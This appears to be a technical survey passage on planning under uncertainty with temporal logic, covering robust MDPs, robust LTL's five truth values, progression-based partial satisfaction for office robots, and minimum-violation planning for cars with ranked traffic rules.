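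The first approver is better when the grant probability exceeds 0.648, which is slightly more than half of the range. Choosing the second could lower the satisfaction probability by at most 0.058 or raise it by at most 0.053, depending on the true grant probability. If every value between 0.6 and 0.7 were equally likely, the first approver would have an average satisfaction probability of 0.722, slightly better than the second. But a designer who wants a figure that holds with 90% probability could count on only 0.678 from the first approver and would again prefer the second.

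In a doctoral thesis, Badings (2025) develops verification methods for cases where only the set of possible values is known and for cases where the values have a probability distribution. With a distribution, what the agent can find out before it acts also matters. Suilen and colleagues give the example of a drone in uncertain weather. If the operator sees the weather first, the planner can compute a policy for that day. Otherwise it needs one policy that works in nearly all weather, which is arguably harder.

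### Independent errors

Robust value iteration assumes that the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen separately for every state and action. This assumption, called *rectangularity*, often allows a worst case that can't actually occur. Suppose a robot has to pass two doors, and a crowd is standing at one of them. The robot gets through the crowded door with probability 0.6 and the free one with probability 0.9, so it passes both with probability 0.54 whichever door is crowded. An interval MDP records only that each door has a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The worst case then has a crowd at both doors, and the guarantee drops to 0.36.

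A similar loss can occur over time. Researchers distinguish *static* uncertainty, where nature must make the same choice whenever the agent returns to a state, from *dynamic* uncertainty, where it can choose again each time. Suilen and colleagues report that, for reward maximisation with independent errors, the two give the same value if agent and nature both use memoryless policies. With a temporal goal, the agent's policy is memoryless only in the product MDP, where each state of the world appears once for each automaton state.

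For example, a robot draws two parts from a bin and needs type A first and type B second. Each draw gives type A with an unknown probability p between 0.4 and 0.6, and type B otherwise. If p is the same for both draws, the chance of success is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.24. In the product, p can be 0.4 for the first draw and 0.6 for the second, which lowers the chance to 0.4 · (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, but a weak one if the contents of the bin do not change. Suilen and colleagues expect such assumptions to affect temporal-logic objectives and call for more research on when they do.

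Planners accept this pessimism because the alternatives are harder to compute. The survey credits Wiesemann and colleagues with classifying the cases for discounted rewards and static uncertainty. If errors are independent across states and actions and the uncertainty set is convex, a program can evaluate a policy in polynomial time, and some optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. If the errors for different actions in the same state are linked, the agent may have to randomise. In one of the survey's examples, the agent can guarantee a reward of only 55 if nature sees its action before choosing the probabilities, but 75 if nature does not. If errors are linked across states, evaluating even a single policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm is known, and an optimal policy may need both randomness and memory of the whole history.

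### From reachability to full LTL

*Robust control of uncertain Markov Decision Processes with temporal logic specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2012) combined robust value iteration with the automata for full LTL. The method builds the product of the uncertain MDP and a deterministic Rabin automaton. The transition probabilities can vary, but no transitions can be added or removed, so the end components in which the agent can satisfy the formula forever stay the same. The remaining problem is to maximise the worst-case probability of reaching one of them.

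If a policy can loop forever without reaching a result, the equation for the values may have more than one solution. The program therefore merges each group of states in which the agent could loop without satisfying the formula into a single state, and adds a terminal state that every policy eventually reaches. Each round of robust value iteration then shrinks the distance between any two value functions by at least a fixed factor, so the iteration converges to the correct values from any starting point. Computing a policy within ε of the optimum takes longer than in the non-robust case by a factor of order log(1/ε).

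As in the approval example, the planner must also avoid optimal actions that postpone progress forever. The program first handles the states with only one optimal action. For each remaining state, it picks an optimal action with a positive probability of reaching a state it has already handled, which guarantees that the agent eventually leaves the loop.

Wolff (2014) tested the method in *Control of Dynamical Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* on a simulated robot that moves like a point on a plane under random disturbances. The model divides the plane into squares, and the robot can try to move to a neighbouring square or stay where it is. Wolff estimated the probabilities of a move's outcomes from 75 simulations. When the robot tried to move up, it succeeded with probability 0.8133, stayed in the same square with probability 0.12, and moved left or right with a combined probability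 of 0.04. With the remaining probability of 0.0267, it crossed several squares at once, which counts as an error in the model.

The robot had to visit three regions in order, never enter an unsafe square, and finally return home and stay there. The formula is

home ∧ F G home ∧ G ¬unsafe ∧ F (R1 ∧ F (R2 ∧ F R3)).

The specification's last part is co-safe, but staying home and staying safe have no good prefixes, so it requires the method for full LTL. The automaton had 8 states and the product had 437. Wolff compared intervals with *likelihood regions*, which contain all transition probabilities that explain the observed data well enough. The intervals approximate these regions and describe the statistical uncertainty less accurately. Computing a policy took 0.47 seconds with exact probabilities, 4.7 seconds with intervals and 5.7 seconds with likelihood regions.

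The policy based on likelihood regions had the highest worst-case satisfaction probability of the three. This is partly by construction, because a robust policy maximises the worst case over its uncertainty set. The comparison does not measure how often each policy would succeed under the disturbances the robot actually meets. Wolff also treated transitions as exact unless they led into an unsafe square.

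### Other uncertainty sets, uses and tools

An *L₁-MDP* uses another kind of uncertainty set, which limits the total error of a probability distribution instead of bounding each transition separately. If the estimate for the first approver is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the total error is at most 0.2, nature can move 0.1 from *granted* to *refused*. The worst case is then 2/3, the same as with the intervals.

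A *multi-environment MDP* lists a finite number of complete models, one of which is true. It can represent the crowd at one of two doors exactly, with one model for each door, so it avoids the drop from 0.54 to 0.36. But it is harder to solve, and deciding whether the agent can reach a goal with probability 1 is PSPACE-complete when the number of environments is arbitrary.

Robust MDPs have also become a standard tool in machine learning. In *safe policy improvement*, a program must use only a fixed dataset to find a policy that, with high confidence, outperforms the one that produced the data. Many solutions build an L₁-MDP from the data. Other learning algorithms assume the most favorable transition probabilities instead of the least favorable. The resulting optimistic policy tends to visit poorly known parts of the environment, which makes exploration efficient.

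In a 2024 survey, Suilen and colleagues found that software support was limited. PRISM and another model checker, Storm, could handle basic interval MDPs, and a package in the programming language Julia had begun to appear. The researchers called for shared benchmarks and for tools that cover L₁-MDPs and more objectives, including temporal logic. DARSY, from 2026, supports co-safe temporal-logic formulas.

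All these methods allow for errors in the probabilities, but only for events the model includes. If the first approver leaves the company and the mailbox rejects every message, no probabilities within the intervals describe what happens.

### Specifications with an assumption

A designer can state explicitly what the agent relies on. Suppose an agent keeps a log of payments by reading a company ledger. The proposition *online* means that the ledger is available, and *logged* means that the agent's log is up to date. The specification is

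G online → G logged,

which means that if the ledger is always online, the log is always up to date.

In ordinary LTL, an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false. Suppose a specification requires an agent to keep updating its log if the ledger is always online ("G online"). If the ledger is offline for a single step, "G online" is false, and the specification is satisfied even if the agent never updates its log again. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, consider this inadequate because environments inevitably violate their assumptions, and nobody can describe in advance every physical environment in which, for example, a car will operate. A planner that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification may also choose an action that can take the ledger offline, because the specification would then be satisfied without keeping a log.

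Robust LTL uses the same formulas as LTL but gives them five truth values instead of two. For a proposition p, the value of "always p" is a string of four bits, the ordinary truth values of G p (always), F G p (always from some step on), G F p (infinitely often) and F p (at least once). Each of these formulas implies the next, so every bit after a 1 is also 1, and only five strings are possible.

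| Value of "always p" | What happens on the trace |
|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step |
| 0111 | p fails at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0011 | p holds infinitely often and fails infinitely often |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | p never holds |

The value 1111 means true, and the other four are degrees of falsehood, from mildest to worst. Tabuada and Neider chose these five values because formulas built from "always" and "eventually" can distinguish only five cases if they depend only on how many times p holds, not on the order. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. The negation of a formula is 0000 if the formula is 1111, and 1111 otherwise.

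A changed definition of implication solves the problem with assumptions. "φ implies ψ" has the value 1111 if the value of ψ is at least that of φ, and otherwise has the value of ψ. A mild violation of the assumption therefore permits only an equally mild violation of the guarantee.

Take a trace on which the ledger is online at step 0, offline at step 1 and online at every step after that. "Always online" has the value 0111. Three agents react in different ways:

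| The log is up to date | Value of "always logged" | Robust value of the implication | Ordinary LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| At step 0 and from step 3 on | 0111 | 1111 | true |
| At step 0 and at every second step after the outage | 0011 | 0011 | true |
| Only at step 0 | 0001 | 0001 | true |

The first agent needs one extra step to recover but still fully satisfies the specification. The other two do not fully satisfy it, although ordinary LTL accepts them. When the implication is not fully true, its value shows how much of the guarantee remains.

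Tabuada and Neider state that the first bit of a robust value always equals the ordinary truth value, but in the last two rows the first bit is 0 while the ordinary implication is true. In a later paper on probabilistic logics, Zimmermann limits the corresponding claim to formulas without implications. In ordinary LTL, a designer can also write the specification as ¬G online ∨ G logged. In robust LTL, this version has the value 1111 on all three traces, so the designer gets the graded behaviour only by using the implication sign.

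### Mild violations and their cost

The five values of robust LTL require no extra information from the designer. Tabuada and Neider contrast this with an earlier method by Bloem and colleagues, which compares how often the system and the environment break their rules but requires the designer to supply error functions. Robust LTL does not distinguish one violation from a million, because both are finite.

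It also ignores how much harm a violation does. The rule "do not pay before approval; never paying is fine" is written (¬pay U approved) ∨ G ¬pay. If the agent makes one unauthorised payment, never pays again and never receives approval, the formula has the value 0111, the mildest degree of falsehood, even though one unauthorised payment may be as serious as many.

The values are more informative for services that run indefinitely. The rule G (request → F answer) has a value of at least 0111 if only finitely many requests remain unanswered. Tabuada and Neider show that this is the same as *strong fairness*, a condition computer scientists had long used, which requires that infinitely many requests lead to infinitely many answers. They take this as evidence that the five values are natural.

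Agents that work in episodes produce finite traces, on which F G p and G F p mean the same thing, so the second and third bits are always equal and the value 0011 cannot occur. On an infinite trace, once p has both held and failed, any of the three middle values is still possible, and no finite prefix can determine which one is correct.

Tabuada and Neider prove that robust LTL can express exactly the same properties as LTL. A designer could therefore write the graded implication as ordinary formulas, one for each bit, but these can be exponentially longer than the original. Translating the robust formula directly into an automaton avoids this growth. For a formula with k subformulas, the automaton has about 5ᵏ states, compared with about 2ᵏ for ordinary LTL. Checking a system against a formula takes time exponential in k and polynomial in the size of the system. Computing a strategy that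 works against every behaviour of the environment takes doubly exponential time.

These are the same kinds of growth as in ordinary LTL, but the computation required can still rise sharply. For the ledger specification, which has five subformulas, 5⁵ is 3,125, while 2⁵ is 32.

### Adding probabilities

Robust LTL evaluates one run at a time, so it cannot express that something should happen in 95% of runs. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (Zimmermann, 2023) adds robust LTL's five truth values to PCTL and PCTL\*, two established logics for such statements. Its results are for Markov chains, which contain no choices of action, so they apply to checking a given policy but not to finding one.

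A probabilistic version of the ledger specification is

P≥0.9 (G online) → P≥0.95 (G logged).

A program evaluates the implication's left-hand side by computing the probability of each of the four properties behind the bits and comparing it with the threshold of 0.9. Suppose the ledger is always online with probability 0.8 and is permanently online from some step on with probability 0.97. The first bit is then 0 and the other three are 1, so the assumption has the value 0111. The implication is then fully true if the log is permanently up to date from some step on with probability at least 0.95.

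Zimmermann proves that this does not raise the complexity above that of the ordinary logics. Checking a formula of robust PCTL takes polynomial time, and the problem is PSPACE-complete for robust PCTL\*, which allows temporal operators to be nested freely. However, the method assumes the transition probabilities are exact. Zimmermann notes that verification results are often highly sensitive to these probabilities and refers to interval models and other robust MDPs for that problem.

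### Co-safe formulas under robust LTL

Only "always" and "release", an operator that can express "always", produce degrees of falsehood, and the co-safe grammar excludes both. An atomic proposition has the value 1111 or 0000, and so does its negation. In Zimmermann's definitions, "next", "eventually" and "until" apply the same rule to each of the four bits separately. "And" and "or" only select one of the values they receive. Every formula in the co-safe grammar therefore has four equal bits, and its robust value matches its ordinary truth value.

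Robust LTL adds nothing to ordinary LTL for a task like "reach the office without touching the stairs". An implication between two co-safe formulas also behaves the same in both logics.

The result is stranger when the assumption contains "always" and the task is co-safe, as in "if the ledger is always online, the agent eventually files its report". The task can only have the value 1111 or 0000. If the agent never files, the implication is 1111 only when the assumption is also 0000, which means the ledger was never online. The specification is therefore equivalent to F online → F filed. If the ledger works for one step and then fails forever, the agent must still file the report, even if filing is now impossible. Under ordinary LTL, a single step offline would satisfy the specification whether or not the agent filed.

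The office agent's task, (¬act U approved) ∧ F act, has the same limitation. Its value is 0000 whether the agent acts without permission, stops after being refused, or obtains approval but never acts. To choose a fallback after a refusal, a planner needs a measure that separates these outcomes.

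## Making progress when the full task is impossible (2013–2019)

Suppose a robot has to make a security check in every office of a building, but one office is locked and stays locked for the rest of the run. The robot can no longer complete the task, so the satisfaction probability is 0 under every policy. A planner that only maximises this probability gives every action the value 0, whether the robot checks the remaining offices or stops in the corridor. Minimising the expected cost of the full task does not help, because a task that can fail has infinite expected cost. But whoever assigned the task would still want the robot to check the other offices.

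*Iterative Temporal Motion Planning for Hybrid Systems in Partially Unknown Environments* (Maly, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2013) gave one answer for robots whose movements are not random. In simulation, a car-like robot drove through an office building with a map that lacked some closed doors and obstacles. When its sensor found one, the robot braked and the program planned again. If the task had become impossible, the program chose a route that would leave the automaton as few edges as possible from an accepting state. In one run, the robot had to visit three regions, found a closed door in front of one, and visited the other two. A 2015 paper by Lacerda and colleagues on partially satisfiable specifications applied this idea to MDPs, so that a single policy covers all the doors the robot might find closed.

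### Distance to acceptance

The method first assigns each automaton state a number that represents its distance from acceptance. An example is the five-state automaton for (¬a U b) ∧ (¬a U c), where b now means that the robot is in office B, c that it is in office C, and a that it is in a forbidden area. The robot has to visit both offices and stay out of the forbidden area until it has done so.

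Counting edges does not work for this automaton. The label {b, c} leads straight from *start* to *accepted*, so *start* and *b seen* are both one edge away from acceptance, and visiting the first office would count for nothing. Lacerda and colleagues therefore weight each edge. If n(q, q′) is the number of labels that take the automaton from q to q′, the distance d(q) is

- 0 if q is accepting;
- the minimum over next states q′ of d(q′) + 1/n(q, q′), if the automaton can still reach an accepting state from q;
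- |Q|, the number of automaton states, if it cannot.

The weights reflect an assumption that a transition is easier to bring about if more labels trigger it.

| State | Labels that lead directly to *accepted* | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| *accepted* | all eight | 0 |
| *b seen* | the four that contain c | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| *c seen* | the four that contain b | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| *start* | {b, c} and {a, b, c} | 1/2 = 0.5 |
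| *failed* | none | 5 |

Another path from *start* goes through *b seen*. Only the label {b} leads to *b seen*, so this path has length 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, which is longer than the direct path.

The distance of 0.5 therefore depends on two labels that place the robot in both offices at once, which is impossible if the offices are separate rooms. With only the four possible labels ∅, {a}, {b} and {c}, the distance would be 2 for *start* and 1 for *b seen*. Reaching the first office takes the robot half of the way with either set of labels, so including the impossible ones does no harm here.

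Impossible labels distort the distance in longer tasks. With three offices and a forbidden area there are 16 labels, and the distance is 0.5 with three offices still to visit, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with one. Visiting the first office therefore reduces the distance by 0.25, while visiting each of the other two reduces it by only 0.125. If the automaton had only the possible labels, each visit would reduce the distance by the same amount.

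In their 2019 journal paper, Lacerda and colleagues replaced 1/n with log₂(2ᵏ/n), where k is the number of propositions. The new formula still counts impossible labels, but the distances for the three offices become 3, 2 and 1, so each visit is worth 1. They call the two versions qualitatively equivalent because both put the states in the same order. However, a planner that maximises an expected sum can make different decisions under the two versions. For example, if one of the three offices is locked, the robot might have to choose between visiting one office for certain and taking a 60% chance of visiting two, with a 40% chance of visiting none. The certain visit scores higher with the 2015 values (0.25 against 0.6 · 0.375 = 0.225), but the gamble scores higher with the 2019 values (0.6 · 2 = 1.2 against 1).

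Both versions deliberately ignore the probabilities in the MDP. Once an office is locked, the robot cannot get to acceptance from any state it can still reach in the product MDP, so a distance measured there would be infinite at all of these states and could not rank them. The automaton does not represent the locked door, so in it a robot that has visited one office is still closer to acceptance than a robot that has visited none.

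### Progress as a reward

The progression of a step from q to q′ is the amount by which it reduces the distance:

p(q, q′) = max{0, d(q) − d(q′)} if the automaton can never return from q′ to q, and 0 otherwise.

With the 2015 values, moving from *start* to *b seen* earns 0.25, and moving from there to *accepted* earns another 0.25. Moving from *start* to *failed* earns 0, although the distance rises from 0.5 to 5.

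The condition about returning prevents the agent from collecting the same progress repeatedly. Suppose a task is to hold a button for two steps in a row, F (hold ∧ X hold). After one step of holding, the automaton is closer to acceptance, but it returns to the start if the agent lets go. Without the condition, the agent could accumulate unlimited progress by pressing and releasing the button forever. With the condition, only the step that completes the task counts as progress, so every run has a finite total.

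To make progression something a planner can maximise, Lacerda and colleagues turn it into a reward on the product MDP. The reward for action a in state (s, q) is the expected progression of the next step:

r((s, q), a) = the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · p(q, δ(q, L(s′))).

Value iteration can then find the policy with the highest expected total progression.

A robot that can make no further progress might keep moving, and its total cost would grow without limit. To prevent this, the planner builds a *trimmed product*, which keeps every product state from which the agent has some chance of making further progress, along with the immediate successors of those states. If no further progress is possible from a successor, the planner removes all its actions, so for planning purposes the run ends there and costs stop. This happens at accepting states and at the state in which the robot has visited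 every office it can enter.

Trimming the product does not change the maximum satisfaction probability or the maximum expected progression, but it makes the minimum expected cost finite even for tasks that may fail.

### Three objectives in strict order

The planner now has three objectives, and pursuing any one alone can lead to poor behaviour. A robot that only minimises cost might ruin the task as quickly as possible, because costs stop once no further progress is possible. If it only maximises progression, it might choose a policy that comes close to acceptance but never reaches it. Suppose one route gives the robot a 30% chance of visiting all three offices and a 70% chance of visiting none, while another always lets it visit exactly two. The second route has more expected progression but no chance of full success.

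Lacerda and colleagues put the objectives in a fixed order of priority:

1. Compute the maximum satisfaction probability p.
2. Among the policies that achieve p, compute the maximum expected progression r.
3. Among the policies that achieve both p and r, choose one with the minimum expected cost.

In the example, the planner takes the 30% route, which averages 0.9 offices instead of 2. According to the journal paper, a designer who dislikes this can put progression first. Policies for several objectives often have to choose actions at random, but here some deterministic policy is always optimal because p and r are extreme values, which don't require randomization.

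The expected cost of the chosen policy averages over successful and failed runs, which can take very different amounts of time, so Lacerda and colleagues also compute the expected cost of successful runs alone. They fix the policy, discard states from which success is impossible, and multiply each remaining transition probability P(s, s′) by v(s′)/v(s), where v(s) is the probability of success from state s. For the office agent that needs approval, v is 7/9 before an answer and 1 after approval. Among successful runs, a request is therefore approved with probability 0.7 · 1/(7/9) = 0.9 and gets no answer with probability 0.1, so a successful run takes 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 requests on average.

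### Three rooms and a fire exit

The 2015 paper tests the method on a simulated office floor with six rooms. The robot starts at node v3 of the map and has to visit rooms at nodes v1, v6 and v18. It should stay away from v0, for example because it could block a fire exit there. The formula is

(¬v0 U v1) ∧ (¬v0 U v6) ∧ (¬v0 U v18).

Each door is open with probability 0.9, and the robot must check a door before going through it. Every movement succeeds except the one from v3 to v4, which ends at v0 instead with probability 0.2.

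The optimal policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.729 (0.9³), the chance that all three doors are open. The robot avoids the direct connection from v3 to v4 and detours through v10, which takes longer, but time has the lowest priority. Using the direct connection once before the last visit would lower the probability to 0.8 · 0.729, or 0.583.

When the robot finds a closed door, it goes to the nearest room it has not visited. Since it tries all three doors, it visits exactly two rooms with probability 0.243, one with probability 0.027 and none with probability 0.001. The journal paper compares this with a planner that only maximises the satisfaction probability. That planner's policy is undefined once a door is found closed, so the robot stops there. On average the robot would visit 2.44 rooms with that planner, compared with 2.7 with progression.

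The expected time is 11.8 minutes overall, 13.8 minutes for successful runs and 6.42 minutes for failed ones. Failed runs are shorter because the robot does not have to drive into closed rooms.

The MDP has 10,206 states, mostly because each of the six doors can be unknown, open or closed, which multiplies the number of positions by 3⁶, or 729. The trimmed product has 21,222 states and took 0.354 seconds to build. Computing the policy took about nine minutes, of which the satisfaction probability took roughly one second, the progression 305 seconds and the cost 227 seconds. Lacerda and colleagues considered this too slow for such a small model.

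The fallback relies on the model's assumption that a door the robot has found closed stays closed, so a single closed door reduces the satisfaction probability to exactly 0. In a real building, someone may open the door ten minutes later. If the model allowed for this, there would still be some chance of full success, and the planner would have to prioritize that chance, even if it meant waiting at the door instead of visiting other rooms.

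### Nested value iteration and real robots

Most of the nine minutes went into the two steps that optimise one objective while holding others at their maximum. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes presented a faster algorithm in *Nested Value Iteration for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*. It handles all three objectives in a single run of value iteration and keeps three numbers for every product state: the probability of success, the expected progression and the expected cost. In each sweep, it computes these numbers for every action available in a state and picks the action with the highest probability of success, breaking ties by higher progression and then by lower cost. It solved the office problem in about ten seconds.

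The comparison allows no trade-offs, so an action loses if its probability of success is lower by even one in a million, however much time it would save. The journal paper mentions an existing variant that tolerates small differences in a higher objective, but predicts little change for its own problem because the three objectives are closely related.

The journal paper also tests larger problems. The extra objectives added noticeable computing time only for the largest ones, such as a floor with ten rooms. The main difficulty was the size of the MDP, which grows exponentially with the number of doors. Trimming helped little, because the robot could still make progress in most states. An alternative method that lets the planner skip parts of a formula with a penalty needed a much larger product and ran out of memory at eight rooms.

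The planner also ran on real robots for up to four months at a time in STRANDS, a European research project. The sites included an elder-care facility in Vienna and offices in the English towns of Tewkesbury and Milton Keynes. The Milton Keynes site was the largest, with more than 2,000 square metres, 94 map nodes and four doors that a person had to hold open for the robot.

There the robot carried objects between people. It drove to the sender, asked for the object, took it to the recipient, and brought it back if the recipient did not take it. It then had to move to one of several parking places so that it would not stay next to someone. The MDP had 10,976 states and the product had 16,672. Building the model, computing the policy and converting it into commands for the robot took less than seven seconds in total, fast enough to plan each delivery when a request arrived.

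These figures show that the method is practical for a robot with a map of this size. The paper does not test the method's guarantees, because it does not compare the predicted success probabilities with how often real deliveries succeeded.

### What still forbids the danger zone

The planner detours through v10 to avoid v0 only because entering v0 would end the chance of success or of further progress. When entering v0 would affect neither, none of the three objectives keeps the robot out.

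Suppose one office is locked and the robot has visited all but one of the others. The only corridor to that last office takes the robot into v0 with probability 0.9. The probability of full success is already 0, so the planner chooses by expected progression. With the 2019 values, this is 0.1 · 1 = 0.1 for going and 0 for staying put. The robot therefore goes, and nine times out of ten it blocks the fire exit. The planner would accept any probability of blocking the exit below 1, because progression never becomes negative.

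Allowing negative progression would penalise entering v0, but the size of the penalty would be arbitrary. In the 2015 version, the distance of a failed state is the number of states in the automaton, which depends on how many offices are in the formula and is unrelated to how dangerous v0 is.

After the last possible visit, the trimmed product has no actions left, so the policy does not specify what the robot should do. If the robot's software stops it where it stands, this may be harmless. If the software starts another task, only that task's formula can keep the robot out of v0. The same is true after a complete success. The paper explains that the robot should always avoid v0, which is in front of the fire exit, but the formula forbids v0 only until the robot has visited the three rooms, so the robot can park there afterward and still satisfy the formula.

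The office agent has the same problem after a refusal. Neither acting nor doing nothing adds any progression, so this state is final and the planner removes both actions. Progression therefore does not solve the problem that maximising the satisfaction probability left open. Whether the agent stops or acts without permission depends on what the surrounding software does when the policy ends.

The journal paper offers a partial check, in which a program computes where the robot is likely to be at the end of a run under a finished policy. A designer could use this to find out how often runs end at v0, but not what the robot does afterwards.

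A more complete fix is to state the prohibition as a safety rule separate from the task. *Iterative Temporal Planning in Uncertain Environments with Partial Satisfaction Guarantees* (Lahijanian, Maly and colleagues, 2016) divides a specification into a co-safe task and a safety rule, each with its own automaton. The robot may leave part of the task undone but must never violate the rule. In one example, a cleaning robot has to stay out of a demonstration area in the lobby even after closed doors have made its task impossible. The product leaves out every transition that would violate the safety rule, so the planner cannot choose one to make progress.

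That method assumes that each movement has a known outcome. In an MDP, an action may lead to a safe state or an unsafe one, so the planner cannot remove only the unsafe outcome. It can instead add a first objective, ahead of the other three, of minimising the probability of ever violating the safety rule. With the rule "do not act before approval; never acting is fine", the office agent stops after a refusal and still succeeds with probability 7/9. On the office floor, the detour already avoids v0 with certainty, so the new objective would not lower the success probability of 0.729.

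A planner that minimises violations first gives up more progress on the task when every useful action carries some risk. If each corridor led to v0 with probability 0.001, the planner would never let the robot leave its starting point, so the designer would have to set an acceptable level of risk. The rule also has to remain in force in the states where the trimmed product ends, because the task no longer gives the robot any reason to obey it there.

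### Tasks that are more than a list of places

The main published objection to progression is that it suits only coverage tasks, such as visiting A, B and C in any order. Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska make this argument about the 2015 paper's measure in *Specification Revision for Markov Decision Processes with Optimal Trade-off*, and write that the measure leads to undesirable behaviour in other tasks. Lahijanian helped introduce the original measure in 2013, so he is partly criticising his own earlier work.

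Lahijanian and colleagues use three cleaning tasks to illustrate the problem. All three have the same co-safe formula because each requires the robot to visit regions 0, 1 and 2 in any order, then region 4 and finally region 3. The robot then finds that closed doors block regions 0 and 4.

| Task | What the robot should still do |
|---|---|
| Water plants and collect a cabinet key (0), turn off a coffee machine (1), clean a blackboard (2), fetch a duster from the cabinet (4), dust a desk (3) | Visit 1 and 2; without the duster, 3 is pointless |
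| The same, but also tidy the desk (3) | Visit 1, 2 and 3; tidying needs no duster |
| Collect rubbish (0, 1, 2), take it to a chute (4), tidy the desk (3) | Visit only 3; collecting rubbish is pointless if the chute is blocked |

A planner that maximises progression sends the robot to regions 1 and 2 and then stops, because visiting region 3 before region 4 would move the automaton to *failed*. This fallback is right for only the first of the three tasks. A better distance measure would not fix this, because all three tasks have the same automaton, and any measure computed only from the automaton gives the same answer for each. The tasks differ in the purpose of each visit, which the temporal-logic formula does not include.

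Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska give the example of a robot that has to take dishes to the kitchen without breaking them and without going through the bedroom. The direct route is partly blocked, and the robot gets through with probability 0.6 and otherwise breaks the dishes. The route through the bedroom is safe. Under the three ordered objectives, the robot would take the direct route, since only that route can satisfy the formula. A person who cares more about the dishes than about the bedroom would prefer the bedroom route. Progression cannot help here, because the task has no intermediate step that would count towards it.

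Lacerda and colleagues discuss this line of work in the 2019 journal paper but address a different point. They concede that their method cannot give up a less important part of a specification to achieve a more important one. They argue that the more flexible methods need larger models or require the designer to decide in advance which propositions may replace which. These drawbacks are real, as the memory failures at eight rooms show, but progression is still unsuitable for ordered tasks. The paper's simulated tests all use coverage tasks with a forbidden node.

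The delivery robot did have an ordered task, and its designers did not leave the fallback to progression. They wrote the acceptable outcomes into the formula:

F ((no object received ∨ delivered ∨ returned) ∧ F parked).

If the recipient is absent, the robot can still satisfy the formula by returning the object to the sender. A designer can use this approach for any task whose likely failures are known in advance, but every alternative in the formula counts as full success. A robot that took the object and handed it straight back would also satisfy the formula, so the model has to prevent that, for instance by allowing a return only after an attempted delivery.

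## Choosing which rule gives way (2013–2026)

A car behind a parked van on a two-lane street can get past only by crossing the centre line or driving over the sidewalk, and its rules forbid both. A designer can settle such a conflict in advance by writing an exception into the formula, as with the delivery robot that may return an object to its sender. But Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, consider it cumbersome and often intractable to list every combination of rules that might conflict. The alternative is to specify which rules matter more and have the planner select which to break. The survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls this problem *minimum-violation synthesis*. Each rule has a penalty for breaking it, and the planner searches for the behaviour with the smallest penalties.

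### Measuring a violation

*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) attaches a reward to each rule. A plan earns the reward only if its whole trace satisfies the rule, and the planner maximises the total. If the designer lists n rules by importance and gives rule i a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ, each rule outweighs all the less important ones combined. With three rules, for example, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1. The algorithm builds one weighted automaton that collects the rewards and searches it once, whereas trying every subset of rules would take up to 2ⁿ planning runs.

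The test is a simulated rescue mission in which a ground vehicle has to bring three captured units back to base while two drones clear the way. Each unit brought back earns 10 points, and each vehicle that survives and returns earns 1. The planner sacrifices a drone and rescues two units, the most the map allows.

All-or-nothing rewards work poorly for a rule like "stay in your lane". A car that leaves its lane for two seconds loses the same reward as one that drives on the wrong side all the way, so after its first breach a car has no incentive to follow the rule. A companion paper, *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013), therefore allows temporary violations and measures them. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extends the method to a car that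 moves continuously.

The *level of unsafety* measures a breach by the steps that must be deleted from the trace so that the remaining steps satisfy the rule. Each deleted step adds a penalty equal to its duration times the rule's weight, and a program looks for the set of deletions with the smallest total penalty. Unlike the graded truth values of robust LTL, this measure distinguishes a short breach from a long one.

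The designer also sorts the rules into classes. Within a class the costs add up. Between classes the order is strict, so the planner looks at a lower class only to break a tie in the classes above it. Reyes Castro and colleagues use three classes:

1. Do not drive on the sidewalk.
2. Do not cross a solid centre line.
3. Drive in the correct direction in the right lane (weight 1 per second), and do not cross a dotted centre line (10 per crossing).

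Suppose the van is parked beside a dotted line and the car has three ways past it.

| Way past the van | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the sidewalk for 3 seconds | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| In the left lane for 5 seconds | 0 | 0 | 5 + 2 · 10 = 25 |
| In the left lane for 12 seconds | 0 | 0 | 12 + 2 · 10 = 32 |

The planner crosses the dotted line and returns after five seconds. The sidewalk has the smallest total, 6 against 25, but the planner rejects it on class 1 before considering anything else.

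To compute such a route, the program adds transitions to each rule's automaton that let it continue after a violation, but with a penalty. It combines these automata with a model of the car's movements and searches for the path with the lowest penalty. The model grows as the program samples more positions on the road, and the route converges to the best one with probability 1.

In one simulation, two obstacles blocked the right lane. Without the rule about dotted lines, the car returned to its lane between the obstacles. With the rule, it stayed on the left until it had passed both, because this gave a level of 84.1, while returning between them would have given 87.4. The researchers also ran the planner on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore, where it overtook a stalled car.

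This ranking could surprise a designer because it puts reaching the destination before all three classes and travel time after them. The car will take the sidewalk if that is the only way past the van. The only outcome the planner forbids outright is a collision with an obstacle. The car will also accept any detour, however long, that reduces a violation. In another simulation, the planner used more computing time to find a much longer route, which lowered the class 3 level from 28.3 to 1.6.

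Rewards of 4, 2 and 1 can express a strict order because a rule is either kept or broken. Halder and colleagues note that no set of weights does this in general when violations are measured on a continuous scale. The usual solution is to run one optimisation per rule, each constrained by the results for the more important rules. Halder and colleagues instead round each violation to one of a few levels and join the levels in binary, most important rule first, into a single number that an ordinary optimiser can minimise. For example, if three rules have levels 0, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 3, the number is 001011 in binary, or 11 in decimal. Rounding also softens the strict order a little, because a difference too small to change a rule's level no longer outweighs all the less important rules.

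Their rules are written in signal temporal logic, whose formulas compare measured quantities, such as the distance to the lane's edge, with limits. The logic therefore provides a size for each violation, whereas LTL planners have to add a separate measure.

### Changing the task at a price

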